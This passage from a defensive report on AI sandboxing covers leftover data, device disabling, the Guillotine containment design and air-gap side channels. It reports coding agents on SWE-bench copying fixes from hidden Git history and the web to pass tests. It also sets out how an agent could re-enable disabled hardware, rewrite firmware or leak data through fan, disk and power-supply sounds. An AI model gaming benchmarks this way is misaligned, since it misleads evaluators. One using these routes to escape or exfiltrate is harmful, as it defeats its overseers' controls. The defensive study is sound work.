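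- Every copy of the key is gone, including any in a backup or with a third party that holds keys for safekeeping.
- The encryption is sound. Recovering the data is only as hard as breaking the weaker of the key and the encryption method.

The second condition is hard to meet when software on the computer does the encryption, because it typically stores its keys in the file system or elsewhere on the same drive. Keys are data too, so the problems with deleting data from flash described above also apply to them. Meijer and van Gastel describe how a drive may first store its key unprotected, then save an encrypted version when the owner sets a password. The controller may write the encrypted version to a new location and leave the unprotected one on the chip.

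The same study casts doubt on the drives' own encryption. It covered models from three manufacturers that together made roughly 60% of the SSDs sold between 2014 and 2018. On many of the models, someone with physical access to the drive could recover all the data without knowing any password, in some cases because the key did not depend on the password. The manufacturers confirmed the problems and released or began work on firmware updates. The results are a reason not to rely on a manufacturer's claims about how a drive handles its keys, but they don't show that cryptographic erase failed on these drives, because Meijer and van Gastel tested locked drives whose keys still existed.

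In *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*, Wei and Swanson recommend destroying the key, which takes milliseconds, and then erasing the blocks. Erasing the blocks takes minutes, but it leaves a drive that someone can check.

Cryptographic erase can also remove part of a drive's contents. Some drives can encrypt separate areas with separate keys, and software can do the same for simulated disks. An owner who gives each sandbox its own key can destroy that key at the end of the session without affecting the other sandboxes. This works only if the keys really are separate, and Meijer and van Gastel warn that a careless design may use one key for the whole drive and store copies of it under different passwords.

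### Snapshots, backups and image layers

For an agent, the most accessible copies of deleted data are often the ones that people keep on purpose. Backups let people restore files after deleting them. Snapshots record the state of a disk, and sometimes also of a virtual machine's memory, so that the owner can go back to it. An agent needs no forensic skill to read either one, only access to where it is stored, and overwriting the original data doesn't affect these copies.

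Deleted files can also remain in a container image, the package of files from which a container starts. An image consists of layers, each recording the changes made by one build step. If one step adds a password file and a later step deletes it, the later layer only records that the file should not appear, and the earlier layer still contains it.

A program in a running container normally sees the image's layers combined, without the deleted file. Anyone who can obtain the image can open its layers separately and recover the file. An agent could do this by downloading the image from the server that distributes it or by controlling the software that runs the containers.

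Builders reuse layers to save time and space, but this also spreads mistakes. According to the research group Epoch AI, the images for SWE-bench, a test of coding ability, are built in three stages, and 850 images for one project rely on 12 images from the middle stage. A password left in one of those 12 would end up in about 70 finished images on average.

### How coding agents found the answers in SWE-bench

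SWE-bench is also the best-documented case of agents using data that somebody thought had been removed. Each task comes from a real bug in a public software project. The agent receives a description of the bug and the project's files from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. Tests then check the result.

The project files in SWE-bench came with their history in Git, the system most programmers use to keep track of changes. Git stores each saved state of a project, called a commit. Setting the project back to an earlier commit changes the files a programmer sees, but the later commits remain in the same folder. Here, the later commits included the fix that the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

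In 2025, people who read the logs of test runs found that some agents had looked up the fix in the later history and copied it. One agent, working on an old version of the testing tool pytest, found that a later version had fixed the bug, and it decided to apply the same fix. Members of the SWE-bench team said they had written code to hide later history and had believed it was sufficient. They also said that only recent models had exploited the gap, in a small fraction of runs, though the search at that time was quick and partial.

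*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this problem from the older worry that a model saw the answers in training. Here the model doesn't need to remember anything, because the answer is in its working environment, where ordinary commands will display it.

#### Repairing the benchmark

The SWE-bench team removed the later history from its images and cleaned them further in early 2026. But people had already copied the old images, and the repair did not change those copies. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, which makes coding tools, was still using images from before the repair when it studied newer models.

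Related benchmarks had the same problem. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the images for a multilingual version had been cleaned only for Python projects. For the rest, the builders had removed the link to the project's online copy but left the history on the disk. After a proper clean-up, none of the eight models tested scored higher, and Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 percentage points, or 24 of the 300 tasks.

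One reason such repairs fail is that Git deletes data much as a file system does. Removing a name such as "main" removes a pointer, but the commit it pointed to stays in storage, and anyone who knows the commit's identifier can still open it. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) therefore removed the names, then the stored commits, and checked that none were left. The check failed in 12 runs, and the system stopped before the agent started.

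Older history can also contain the answer. *Code Isn't Memory* found five further runs in which the agent had opened a commit that predated the bug report and changed one of the relevant files. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a bug that returned after an earlier repair. An agent with access to the full history found a commit containing the change it needed and followed it almost line by line. The benchmark's normal set-up prevents this by deleting the whole history and starting a new one with a single commit.

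That is the surest method, but it takes away something programmers legitimately use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a compromise that removes everything after the date of the bug report and blocks network access. *SWE-Time* (2026), whose tasks require agents to investigate a project's past, instead builds a separate copy containing only the permitted history.

Agents can also find the repair on the web. Jain had a model review 731 runs by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The agent had taken the repair from the history in 9% of the runs and had found it on the public web in 57%. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and its own model's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because Cursor made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each one lowered the scores.

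Even an installed program can reveal that a solution exists. In one task, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy already on the machine. The bug did not appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the solution.

These agents were trying to pass a test and, judging by the logs, only searched the places where a programmer would look. Finding the data took no unusual skill. An owner who deletes something sensitive from a project before handing it to an agent should expect the agent to come across any version still in the history, possibly without looking for it.

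### Data left in memory

Main memory loses its contents without power, but not instantly. Wei and colleagues mention experiments, known as cold-boot attacks, that recovered data from memory chips after the power went off. Software disk encryption is vulnerable to these attacks because it typically keeps its key in main memory while the computer is on. Meijer and van Gastel point to a defence that keeps the key in the processor's registers instead. Cold-boot attacks need someone at the machine, so they concern its physical security more than what an agent can do from inside.

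Software inside the sandbox may be able to read data that another program left in memory if the system doesn't clear that memory before reassigning it. The common operating systems clear main memory, but graphics processors have been less consistent. In January 2024, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits showed that on some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read what another had left in a fast memory area on the chip. They used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. The manufacturers released or planned patches, and an owner can also avoid the problem by not letting a sandbox share a graphics processor with anything confidential.

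### A password saved by mistake

Suppose a developer preparing a project for an agent saves the password to the company's customer database in a settings file. That afternoon, the developer commits the project to Git and builds a container image from it. A backup runs overnight. The next morning, the developer notices the mistake and deletes the file.

The table lists where the password may still be and how to remove each copy.

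| Where the copy is | Who can read it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Free space on the disk | Software that can read the disk directly | Clearing the whole drive, or giving the agent a new disk |
| Old pages on the flash chips | Someone who dismantles the drive or takes over its firmware | A sanitise command that works, cryptographic erase or destruction |
| Git history | Anyone with a copy of the project, including the agent | Rewriting the history and deleting the old commits in every copy, or starting a new history |
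| An earlier layer of the image | Anyone who can obtain the image | Rebuilding the image from clean files and deleting the old one wherever it is stored |
| Last night's backup | Anyone with access to the backups | Deleting that backup, or destroying its key if it has a separate one |
| Memory of a program that loaded the file | Software with enough privilege on the same machine | Stopping the program and then switching the machine off |

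If the agent has already worked on the project, the password may also be in the session log and in the records of the company that runs the model.

The developer could work through all of these and still miss one, such as a colleague's copy of the project on a laptop. So the developer should first change the database password, which makes every copy of the old password useless, including those nobody has found, unless it also opens something else. The cleaning is still worth doing because the settings file may contain other things, but it is much less urgent.

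Some secrets can't be changed, though. If the file had contained customers' medical records, changing a password would not have made the old copies harmless. The developer would have had to find every copy or, more realistically, build the sandbox on a machine that had never held the records and give the sandbox no access to the backups.

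## When a device is switched off, is it really off?

Some capabilities come from a device, such as a camera or a wireless card, so deleting files doesn't remove them. Most ways of disabling a device leave it in the machine, often with power. *Evil Never Sleeps* (Classen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Bluetooth chip in an iPhone 11, 12 or 13 can keep transmitting for up to 24 hours after somebody switches the phone off, so that the owner can find it if it is lost. The phone's power-management hardware can supply the wireless chips while the main processor is off, and no software update can remove that ability.

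The table follows the wireless card from the first section through six states, ordered by how well each one holds against software.

| State of the wireless card | What brings it back | Can software do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A setting in the operating system turns the radio off | Changing the setting | Yes, with permission to change it |
| The driver is not loaded | Loading the driver, or writing a new one | Yes, if the system accepts new drivers |
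| An option in the computer's firmware disables the card | Changing the option or rewriting the firmware | Often, with enough privilege or a flaw in the firmware |
| A fuse in the chip disables the radio | Interfering with the chip physically, or replacing it | No, if the chip obeys the fuse whatever firmware it runs |
| A switch has cut the card's power | Moving the switch | No |
| The card is not in the machine | Plugging in a card or an adapter | No |

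The order would be different for a person in the room, who can flip a switch in a second but might need a laboratory to bypass a fuse.

### Settings and drivers

Linux has a system called rfkill for turning off radio transmitters. The kernel documentation's *rfkill* page distinguishes a "soft block", which software sets, from a "hard block", which software cannot override. A program with the right permission can lift a soft block on the wireless card.

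The device may also keep running after it is turned off in the settings. *Frankenstein* (2020), a study of Bluetooth security, found that turning Bluetooth off in the settings of iOS 12 or 13 did not reset an iPhone's Bluetooth chip. The chip could still connect to other devices if it received commands directly.

Unloading the driver goes a little further, because it leaves the operating system with no code to control the card until someone loads the driver again or writes a new one. What the card can do in the meantime depends on its design. The Broadcom chips in Varankin's project get their firmware from the driver, so they probably do very little until a driver has run. Other devices store their own firmware and run it as soon as they have power.

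### Firmware switches

A computer's start-up firmware usually has a menu for disabling parts such as the camera or the wireless card. The operating system may not detect a disabled part at all, and reinstalling the system won't bring it back. But firmware is software, and the computer's owner or manufacturer can often rewrite it to fix faults or add features. An agent that can also rewrite it can re-enable any part that is disabled only in firmware, and could make changes that survive wiping the disk.

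An ordinary computer also has a lot of firmware to worry about. NIST notes that almost all electronic devices contain some, so the main board, the disk and probably the camera and network card each have their own.

A "hard block" may still rely on firmware. An older version of the Linux kernel documentation defines a hard block as one that works "fully in hardware or firmware" and that the kernel's driver can't override. This is accurate as far as the driver is concerned, but someone who rewrites the firmware may be able to bypass a block that relies on it.

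A similar problem arose in 2021, when Intel launched its Alder Lake processors. Intel said it had "fused off" AVX-512, a set of instructions for calculating with many numbers at once, but AnandTech's *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* found the instructions present and working. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Reportedly Kills AVX-512 on Alder Lake CPUs*, nearly every motherboard manufacturer let users turn them on through the firmware.

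Intel responded with new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, but the manufacturer MSI released firmware that got around it, according to PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good*. In its support note *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?*, last reviewed in March 2022, Intel acknowledged that certain early desktop chips had no such fuse and said it planned to fuse later ones.

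AVX-512 is harmless, and its users wanted every feature of the processor they had paid for. Still, an owner who relied on the word "fused" would not have known that a firmware switch controlled AVX-512.

### What signed firmware adds

A firmware setting that switches off a device works only as long as nobody tampers with the firmware. *Asset*, a guide to threats against firmware, describes two ways of changing it. An attacker might modify the firmware directly if the memory that stores it isn't locked, or send a malicious update if updates aren't authenticated. A device generally needs write protection against the first attack and signing against the second.

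The manufacturer signs firmware by using a secret key to compute a signature for each release. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and refuses any release whose signature is wrong. An agent that changes even one byte of the firmware would need a new signature, and if the signing method is sound, it can't compute one without the secret key, however well it programs.

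The iPhones in the 2022 study had three wireless chips with different levels of protection. The firmware on the contactless payment chip was both encrypted and signed, while the firmware on the chip that measures distances by radio was only signed. The Bluetooth firmware had neither protection, and Classen and colleagues showed that they could alter it to run their own code while the phone was off. An attacker would first need control of the phone's operating system or another way into the chip, which the researchers call a strong precondition. They also found that such code could not secretly record a conversation and transmit it, because sound from the microphone passes through another processor that doesn't run while the phone is off.

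Signing requires the owner to trust the manufacturer and its keys. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign whatever they like, and the manufacturer can sign a release that turns a disabled device back on. The public key also needs protection, because an attacker who could replace it could make the device accept a different signer. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* therefore includes the keys in the "root of trust", the part of a system that everything else relies on. Signed firmware can still contain flaws, and an agent may be able to reinstall an old signed release with a known flaw unless the device blocks earlier versions.

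The device must also check the signature properly. GCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (August 2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, recorded that two Lenovo webcams did not. Someone with physical access could install any firmware on them over USB until version 4.8.0 fixed the fault.

Even perfect signing would leave the chip's ordinary commands open to misuse. Classen and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the phone's operating system could configure the location feature for their own benefit without changing any firmware. A computer also contains parts from many manufacturers, so protecting the main firmware may not protect the rest. A disk controller, for example, may need its own root of trust, according to TechTarget.

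*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) recommends that manufacturers build in ways to detect unauthorised firmware changes and recover from them, as well as ways to prevent them. An owner who can reliably restore known firmware between sessions can limit how long an agent's changes last, but not what the agent does during a session.

### Fuses in the chip

A fuse in a chip is a tiny memory element that stores a one or a zero and can be changed only once. In a typical design, other circuits read this value when the chip starts and enable or disable the feature accordingly, but the feature's wiring stays intact. Software can't restore the fuse, but the feature stays off only if those circuits read the value correctly and nothing overrides them later.

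In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, which makes small computers and chips, offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret value from this kind of memory in its RP2350 processor. Nobody succeeded within a month, so it doubled the prize and extended the contest to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip. In one, the chip started with its debugging functions on, although its fuses were set to disable them. The fuses had not changed, but the chip had misread them.

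In July 2025, Raspberry Pi announced a revised chip that fixes three of the four winning attacks, in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. The remaining attack reads stored values directly from the memory, which is painstaking and expensive. This matters to an owner who keeps a secret key there, but reading those values doesn't turn a disabled radio back on.

For a sandbox, the results are fairly encouraging, because an agent can't physically interfere with a chip. But they don't rule out a software attack. They also concern one chip whose maker publishes its faults, whereas the buyer of a wireless card rarely learns what its fuses control.

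### A microphone and a camera light

A switch on the outside of a computer does not always break a circuit. The Linux documentation notes that a wireless switch may be "just that, a button", which only sends a signal to software. The software can ignore that signal or reverse its effect. Two of Apple's designs show why the owner needs to know what lies between the switch and the device.

Apple introduced a hardware disconnect for laptop microphones in 2018, which 9to5Mac (2018) covered when Apple published a guide to its T2 security chip. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes one or more sensors that detect when the lid has closed, for example by its angle, and send an electrical signal through simple logic circuits that nobody can reprogram. After a delay of up to half a second, these circuits disable the microphone by interrupting either the lines that carry its data to the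 processor or an input it needs, such as its clock signal, depending on the model. If the sensors need calibrating, the factory does this once and then permanently locks the sensitive settings.

Apple says the design prevents any software, including the kernel and the firmware, from using the microphone while the lid is closed. In this report's terms, that is a physical guarantee that holds only while the lid is closed. An agent can't open or close the lid, but a person who opens it ends the protection. Apple also says that some early T2 laptops did not implement the disconnect in hardware alone, so the guarantee depends on the laptop model. The camera has no such disconnect because the closed lid covers it.

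*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that the cameras built into Apple computers until about 2008 could record video with their green recording light off. The light was wired to the image sensor and was meant to come on whenever the sensor produced pictures. People who spied on others through webcams had told each other on forums that nobody could disable the light because it was built into the hardware. But the connection worked as intended only with the right firmware in the camera, and an ordinary program without administrator rights could replace that firmware.

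The same weakness had a second consequence, which is more directly relevant to sandboxes. Software inside a virtual machine that had access to the camera could use the camera to run commands on the real computer. Virtual machines don't normally have this access, but a user might grant it for a video call.

Brocker and Checkoway wrote a kernel extension that blocked attempts to replace the firmware. They acknowledged that an attacker with administrator rights could get past it, as with any defence in the kernel, and concluded that the proper solution was in hardware. They recommended a light controlled only by hardware, for instance one that comes on whenever the sensor receives power. They also advised manufacturers to store the firmware in the camera and have the camera accept only signed updates. Their result applies to one generation of cameras, and they made no claim about later ones.

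Both of Apple's designs used wires. Software can't rewrite anything between the lid and the microphone's disconnect, but the camera had rewritable firmware that could change what the wire's signal meant. An owner who hears that a switch or light is "in hardware" should ask whether firmware can change how it behaves.

A light is also a much weaker measure than a disconnect, because it helps only if someone sees it and reacts. Brocker and Checkoway recount how an American school district took more than 30,000 pictures through the cameras of its pupils' MacBooks over 18 months. The light worked correctly, flashing briefly with each picture.

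In 2026 Apple went back to using software for part of this job with the MacBook Neo, which shows its camera indicator as a dot on the screen. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* says that system software and dedicated circuits together prevent untrusted software from using the camera without showing the dot, even if that software controls the kernel. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) quotes the developer Guilherme Rambo, who explains that the indicator runs in an isolated part of the chip with its own small operating system and calls it "almost as secure" as a hardware light. The indicator is probably far safer than the 2008 design, but it is still an obstacle, because it works only if the isolated software has no flaw an attacker can reach.

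### Taking the device out

Cutting the power to a whole computer is harder than it used to be, because so many devices have a built-in battery and no mechanical switch. Classen and colleagues suggest that future phones could have a switch that disconnects the battery. The owner of a desktop computer can unplug it. For a single component, the surest course is to remove it or buy a machine without it.

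Removing hardware can be awkward when one chip does several jobs. In the iPhones of the 2022 study, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi share a chip, so nobody could remove one and keep the other. The remaining parts may also be able to do the missing part's work. For example, a computer without speakers can still make some sound, as the next section explains. Sometimes leaving out part of a device is enough. One-way links, covered in a later section, apply this idea to network connections.

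### Guillotine

Most of these measures adapt an ordinary computer. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes designing one from the start to hold an AI model that may be trying to escape. The model itself runs inside this computer, whereas many of the sandboxes in the first section contain only the commands an agent sends.

Guillotine combines a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, with special hardware. On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the virtual machine take turns on the same processor cores (the units that carry out instructions) and share memory. The hypervisor's work can leave traces there that may reveal information about it to software inside the virtual machine. Guillotine gives each side its own cores and memory. No wires connect the AI model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model cannot read that memory even if every program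 on its side is hostile.

The model's cores have no direct connection to the network, disks or graphics processors either. To use one of these, the model writes a request into a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, then alerts a hypervisor core. The hypervisor checks the request and, if it passes, operates the device and returns the result.

The hypervisor's cores can also pause the model's cores, inspect their memory and cut their power. They can configure the model's memory hardware so that the model can't add new program code while it runs. This would prevent the model from replacing a deleted driver with one it writes itself, at least for code that runs directly on the model's cores.

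The hardware in this design ensures that every request goes through the hypervisor, but whether a harmful request gets any further depends on software. The hypervisor has to handle requests from a hostile sender without error, so Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that its code is correct, as other researchers have produced for small systems such as seL4. The hypervisor's software also includes a misbehaviour detector, which has to recognise when the model is doing something dangerous. Mickens and colleagues sketch some possible methods but otherwise treat the detector as a "black box" and assume that it can be trusted. That leaves a large part of the problem unsolved, because a well-formed network request can still do harm.

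If the detector raises an alarm, the operators can move the model through increasingly strict levels of isolation, which resemble the states of the wireless card:

- In normal operation the model can use its connections, subject to the hypervisor's checks. "Probation" adds restrictions or extra logging.
- "Severed" blocks every connection but leaves the model's cores on for inspection. The hypervisor's software enforces this.
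- "Offline" cuts the power and physically disconnects the cables in a way the operators can reverse.
- "Decapitation" damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them by hand.
- "Immolation" destroys the machine and the equipment around it, for example by fire or flooding.

The design accounts for the risk that a model might persuade an operator to help it. Three of seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. The control console and the hypervisor's cores also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if these stop. Inspectors would check the machine for tampering and for any new hardware added at the model's suggestion.

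Guillotine isn't air-gapped in normal operation, although Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, describes it that way. The model can exchange data with the network through the hypervisor. There is a physical gap only from the "offline" level onwards, when the model is no longer running.

Mickens and colleagues presented Guillotine at a workshop as a research direction and report no prototype. Some of its parts exist separately, including verified hypervisors and Apple processors that lock program code in memory in a similar way. The separate cores and memory would need new processor designs. Nobody has measured how much checking every request would slow a large model, which does most of its calculation on graphics processors. Operators could adopt the voting rule now, without new processors, by requiring several people to agree before anyone reconnects a cable.

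## What leaks from a computer that has no network connection?

A computer is air-gapped when it has no network connection to the outside. An owner can create an air gap by unplugging the cables and taking out every wireless chip, and no software can undo that. But the computer still uses electricity, gives off heat and makes noise, and all three change with the work it is doing. Someone who measures these changes may learn what the computer is working on, and a program on the computer may be able to send them a message by varying its work.

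### Why a working computer gives off signals

Computers handle data by switching electric currents on and off, billions of times a second in fast circuits. Kuhn's 2006 survey, *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, explains that each switch gives off a brief electromagnetic pulse. Shorter pulses spread their energy over a wider range of radio frequencies. A pulse that lasts a billionth of a second has most of its energy below 1 gigahertz, a range that includes ordinary radio and television. The wires inside the machine and the cables attached to it act as unintended antennas.

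Even circuits with no moving parts make a little noise. A processor needs a steady voltage, but the power it draws depends on what it is calculating, so a regulating circuit has to keep adjusting the current. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) explain that the changing currents make coils and capacitors in this circuit vibrate. People can sometimes hear the vibration as a faint whine.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a busy processor warms the air around it. Changes in the power it draws can also show up on the mains cable. Screens and indicator lights give off light, and an observer doesn't always need to see them directly. Kuhn reports that the text on an old cathode-ray screen can be reconstructed from the screen's glow on a nearby wall. The same technique fails with flat screens because they update a whole row of pixels at once.

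Software influences all of these effects because it determines what the hardware does. A program that calculates makes the processor draw more power than one that waits, and a program that opens a file may move the arm of a hard disk. The operating system can block a program from using the loudspeakers or the network card, but any program it runs will still use power.

### TEMPEST

The American military learned of the problem during the Second World War, according to *TEMPEST*, a partly declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA). TEMPEST was the agency's cover name for the problem. Bell Telephone had sold the armed forces a machine for encrypting teleprinter messages. While testing one, a researcher noticed that a measuring instrument in a distant part of the laboratory registered a spike each time the machine advanced a step. The spikes revealed the unencrypted text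 of the message.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road from one of the Corps' cipher centres and about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded for about an hour, then took three or four hours to work out roughly three quarters of the text that had passed through the centre.

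Bell suggested shielding the machines, filtering their power and signal lines, and using other signals to mask whatever still escaped. It built a shielded and filtered version, but the casing trapped heat and made the machine hard to operate and repair, so the Signal Corps turned it down. The Corps instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each communications centre. That zone extended only about 50 feet from its middle, less than the distance from which Bell's engineers had read the messages.

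After the war, most of the people who knew about the problem returned to civilian life, and nobody seems to have followed it up until 1951. That year the CIA, while experimenting with the same model, read plain text a quarter of a mile (400 metres) along the signal line. Filters reduced the leakage along the line fairly well but did not reduce the radio emissions.

The first of many new policies required each station to control the ground for 200 feet (61 metres) in all directions, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals would mix, or obtain a waiver. The NSA history calls the distance "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably maintain. The cryptographers believed that reading signals from that far away would be extremely difficult with the instruments of the time, but they had no hard evidence that it was impractical. Anyone adopting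 a published safety distance today would do well to find out how it was chosen.

Every cipher machine that the Americans tested gave off signals. By 1955 they had tried hydraulic parts instead of electrical ones, several kinds of motor and battery, and wiring meant to make every character produce the same signal, but none of these worked very well.

Sound was easier to block. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording, so the danger came mainly from microphones in the same room. Ordinary soundproofing tiles made such a microphone more effective, because they reduced echoes and left a clearer signal. The Americans also found that microphones in their buildings in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow, probably planted to overhear conversations, could pick up the machines well enough to reveal messages.

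These were electromechanical machines, so the distances are a poor guide to how far a modern computer leaks. The history is also the NSA's own account, with few measurements and several passages blacked out. It is more useful as a record of how defenders behaved. They knew of a working remedy from the start but rejected it as inconvenient, then relied for years on untested distances.

### Reading a screen with a television

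In 1985, van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch post and telephone company, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that an ordinary television with about $15 worth of extra parts could reproduce the contents of a computer screen. People outside the military had assumed that only professionals with sophisticated equipment could eavesdrop in this way.

The picture was clear from about 50 metres away if the screen had a plastic case, and from about 10 metres if the case was metal. The paper's estimates for better conditions are 1 kilometre and 200 metres. In February 1985, van Eck's team tried the method in London with the BBC, using a van with an antenna on a 10-metre mast. They worked in daylight in front of many onlookers, and nobody asked what they were doing. The Dutch radio authorities had also had several complaints from viewers whose televisions were picking up information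 from a nearby travel agency by accident.

All the screens that van Eck tested complied with the proposed international limits on radio interference. Those limits are meant to protect radio and television reception, and a signal too weak to disturb reception may still be strong enough to read. Compliance is therefore no evidence that a computer doesn't leak data.

Van Eck considered several remedies. A complete metal shield would almost eliminate the radiation, but a usable terminal needs openings for the screen, keyboard, cables and air. Special materials can cover these, but they might double or triple the terminal's price. For about $20 a terminal, a manufacturer could instead make the screen draw its lines in an order that depended on a secret key. This would not stop a well-equipped eavesdropper, but van Eck thought it adequate for homes and most offices.

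Putting many terminals in one room did not help, because each radiated most strongly at its own frequencies and an eavesdropper could still pick one out. This casts some doubt on the NSA's rule about running ten teleprinters together, though the comparison isn't exact. A screen is an unusually easy target because the computer sends it the same picture dozens of times a second, whereas a teleprinter sends each character once.

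Kuhn found some newer flat screens considerably easier to eavesdrop on than many cathode-ray models, because of the fast digital cables that feed them. He received readable text from a laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, in an office building with well over a hundred other computers. An agent's computer often has no screen or screen cable attached, which eliminates most of this leak, but the rest of the machine still gives off radio waves.

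### Hearing an encryption key

Genkin and colleagues showed in 2013 that the faint noise from a laptop's circuits could reveal an encryption key. They recovered complete 4096-bit keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, from several models of laptop running the free encryption program GnuPG. Recovering a key took up to an hour. They could record the noise with a mobile phone 30 centimetres from the laptop or a sensitive directional microphone 4 metres away, and they later extended the range to 10 metres.

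Fan noise and other programs usually didn't prevent the attack, because the useful sounds were mostly higher in pitch than ordinary room noise. But the laptop had to decrypt messages the attacker had specially prepared. These could arrive by e-mail on a connected computer, but an attacker would need another way to get them onto an air-gapped one.

Metal cages that block radio waves gave no protection, because a computer inside a cage needs air and the ventilation holes let sound through. When the researchers covered such a vent with cardboard, the signal disappeared. (A later section looks at how far shielding can go, including an experiment called ODINI in which magnetic signals got out of a metal cage.)

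GnuPG's developers responded to the attack by changing their software. Genkin and colleagues had told them about it and helped them test a defence, and the developers released new versions on the day the results became public. The new versions alter the calculation so that its overall pattern no longer depends on the secret key in a way this attack can use. Genkin and colleagues argue that changing the software is usually cheaper than stopping the hardware from leaking, since most of what a computer does isn't secret and only a few programs need protection.

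The laptops are as noisy as before. A listener may still be able to tell that a computer has switched from one key to another, and the researchers could hear whether the processor was busy or idle on almost every machine they tested. This matters mainly if the program is an agent trying to leak information, because any program can make a processor busy.

### Computers that run AI models

Graphics processors can also leak information about the AI models they run. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the processors' electromagnetic emissions. With a probe close to the chip, they recovered some of a neural network's parameters from the specialised units that do most AI calculations, which nobody had done before. They also detected leakage through glass from a processor running language models 100 centimetres away. They describe that part of the work as exploratory,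 and it does not show that a model could be copied from that distance.

In October 2026, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* reported attacks that recovered a language model's output and users' prompts from the electromagnetic emissions of the device running it. Earlier attacks had mostly recovered a model's structure, parameters or input data.

These leaks come from the computer that runs the model. For most sandboxes that is a separate machine, perhaps in a remote data centre, but in a design such as Guillotine it is the sandbox itself.

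### Sending messages without loudspeakers

In all the cases so far, the computer leaked data by accident. A hostile program can also leak data on purpose, for example by playing sounds too high for people to hear but within range of a nearby microphone. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) studies a version in which the microphone is in a smartwatch that someone is wearing.

Operators of sensitive computers often forbid loudspeakers and disable the audio hardware, which security researchers call an "audio gap". This is the kind of removal that concerns the owner of a sandbox. Guri and others at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev have run a series of experiments to test whether an audio gap stops a computer from sending messages by sound.

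*Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) showed that a computer can send data through the noise of its cooling fans. The test used an ordinary Dell desktop without loudspeakers as the sender and an ordinary Samsung phone as the receiver, in a computer laboratory with seven workstations and the air conditioning on. The phone received 15 bits a minute from 1 metre away and 10 bits a minute from 4 and 8 metres. At the higher rate, a 128-bit encryption key would take about nine minutes to send and a one-megabyte file about a year.

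The paper says that passwords and keys can leave the computer this way, but the transmissions it illustrates are test patterns of eight bits or fewer. People in the room could also hear the fans change speed. Older fans with three wires are unsuitable because they have no input for controlling their speed, though other fans in the same computer may still be usable. Software usually can't control the fan in the power supply either.

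Later in 2016, Guri and colleagues published *DiskFiltration*, which describes how to send data through the noise of a hard disk's moving arm. They tested five internal disks and one external disk, again using a Samsung phone as the receiver in a laboratory with ordinary background noise. They report a rate of 180 bits a minute and a distance of up to 2 metres. They probably didn't reach that rate at that distance, because the 180-bit figure is for quiet places and the test they illustrate at 2 metres ran at about 40 bits a minute.

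An owner could prevent both by choosing a computer with a solid-state drive and no fans. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (Guri, 2020) therefore uses the power supply, which every computer needs. Its components make faint sounds that change with the processor's workload, and a program can influence that workload without administrator rights or direct hardware access.

Results varied widely between computers. Guri tested three desktops, a server, a very small desktop and a Raspberry Pi. The server and one of the desktops gave only weak signals, and most of the later measurements used computers with stronger ones. The paper's summary gives a rate of 50 bits a second from 5 metres, while its conclusion gives the same rate from 2.5 metres. The detailed measurements show that rate only from about 1 metre, with up to 10% of the bits wrong. They also show 5 bits a second from 6 metres, with about 1% wrong, but that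 result came from an additional computer with an unusually loud power supply.

The table shows what an owner would have to remove in each case. It is based on the countermeasures in the three papers, except the remark about deleted data, which comes from the earlier section on that subject.

| Source of the sound | What would remove it | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeakers | Taking them out and disabling the audio hardware | Other parts of the computer still make sound |
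| Cooling fans | Water cooling or refrigeration | Expensive to install widely; quieter fans only reduce the noise |
| Hard disk | A solid-state drive | Cost, and deleted data is harder to erase from one |
| Power supply | Nothing, if the computer is to run | Quieter models only reduce the noise |

The papers also discuss measures that leave the part in place. Security software could watch for suspicious use of the fans, disk or processor, but hostile software with enough privilege can evade it, and heavy processor use is normal. Noise detectors give false alarms. Background noise can drown out the signal, but it annoys the people working nearby. A soundproof case would block the signal, but the researchers consider this too expensive for large numbers of computers. All three papers recommend keeping phones and other recording devices away from sensitive machines, although the fan and power-supply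 papers note that some sites lack the space for this.

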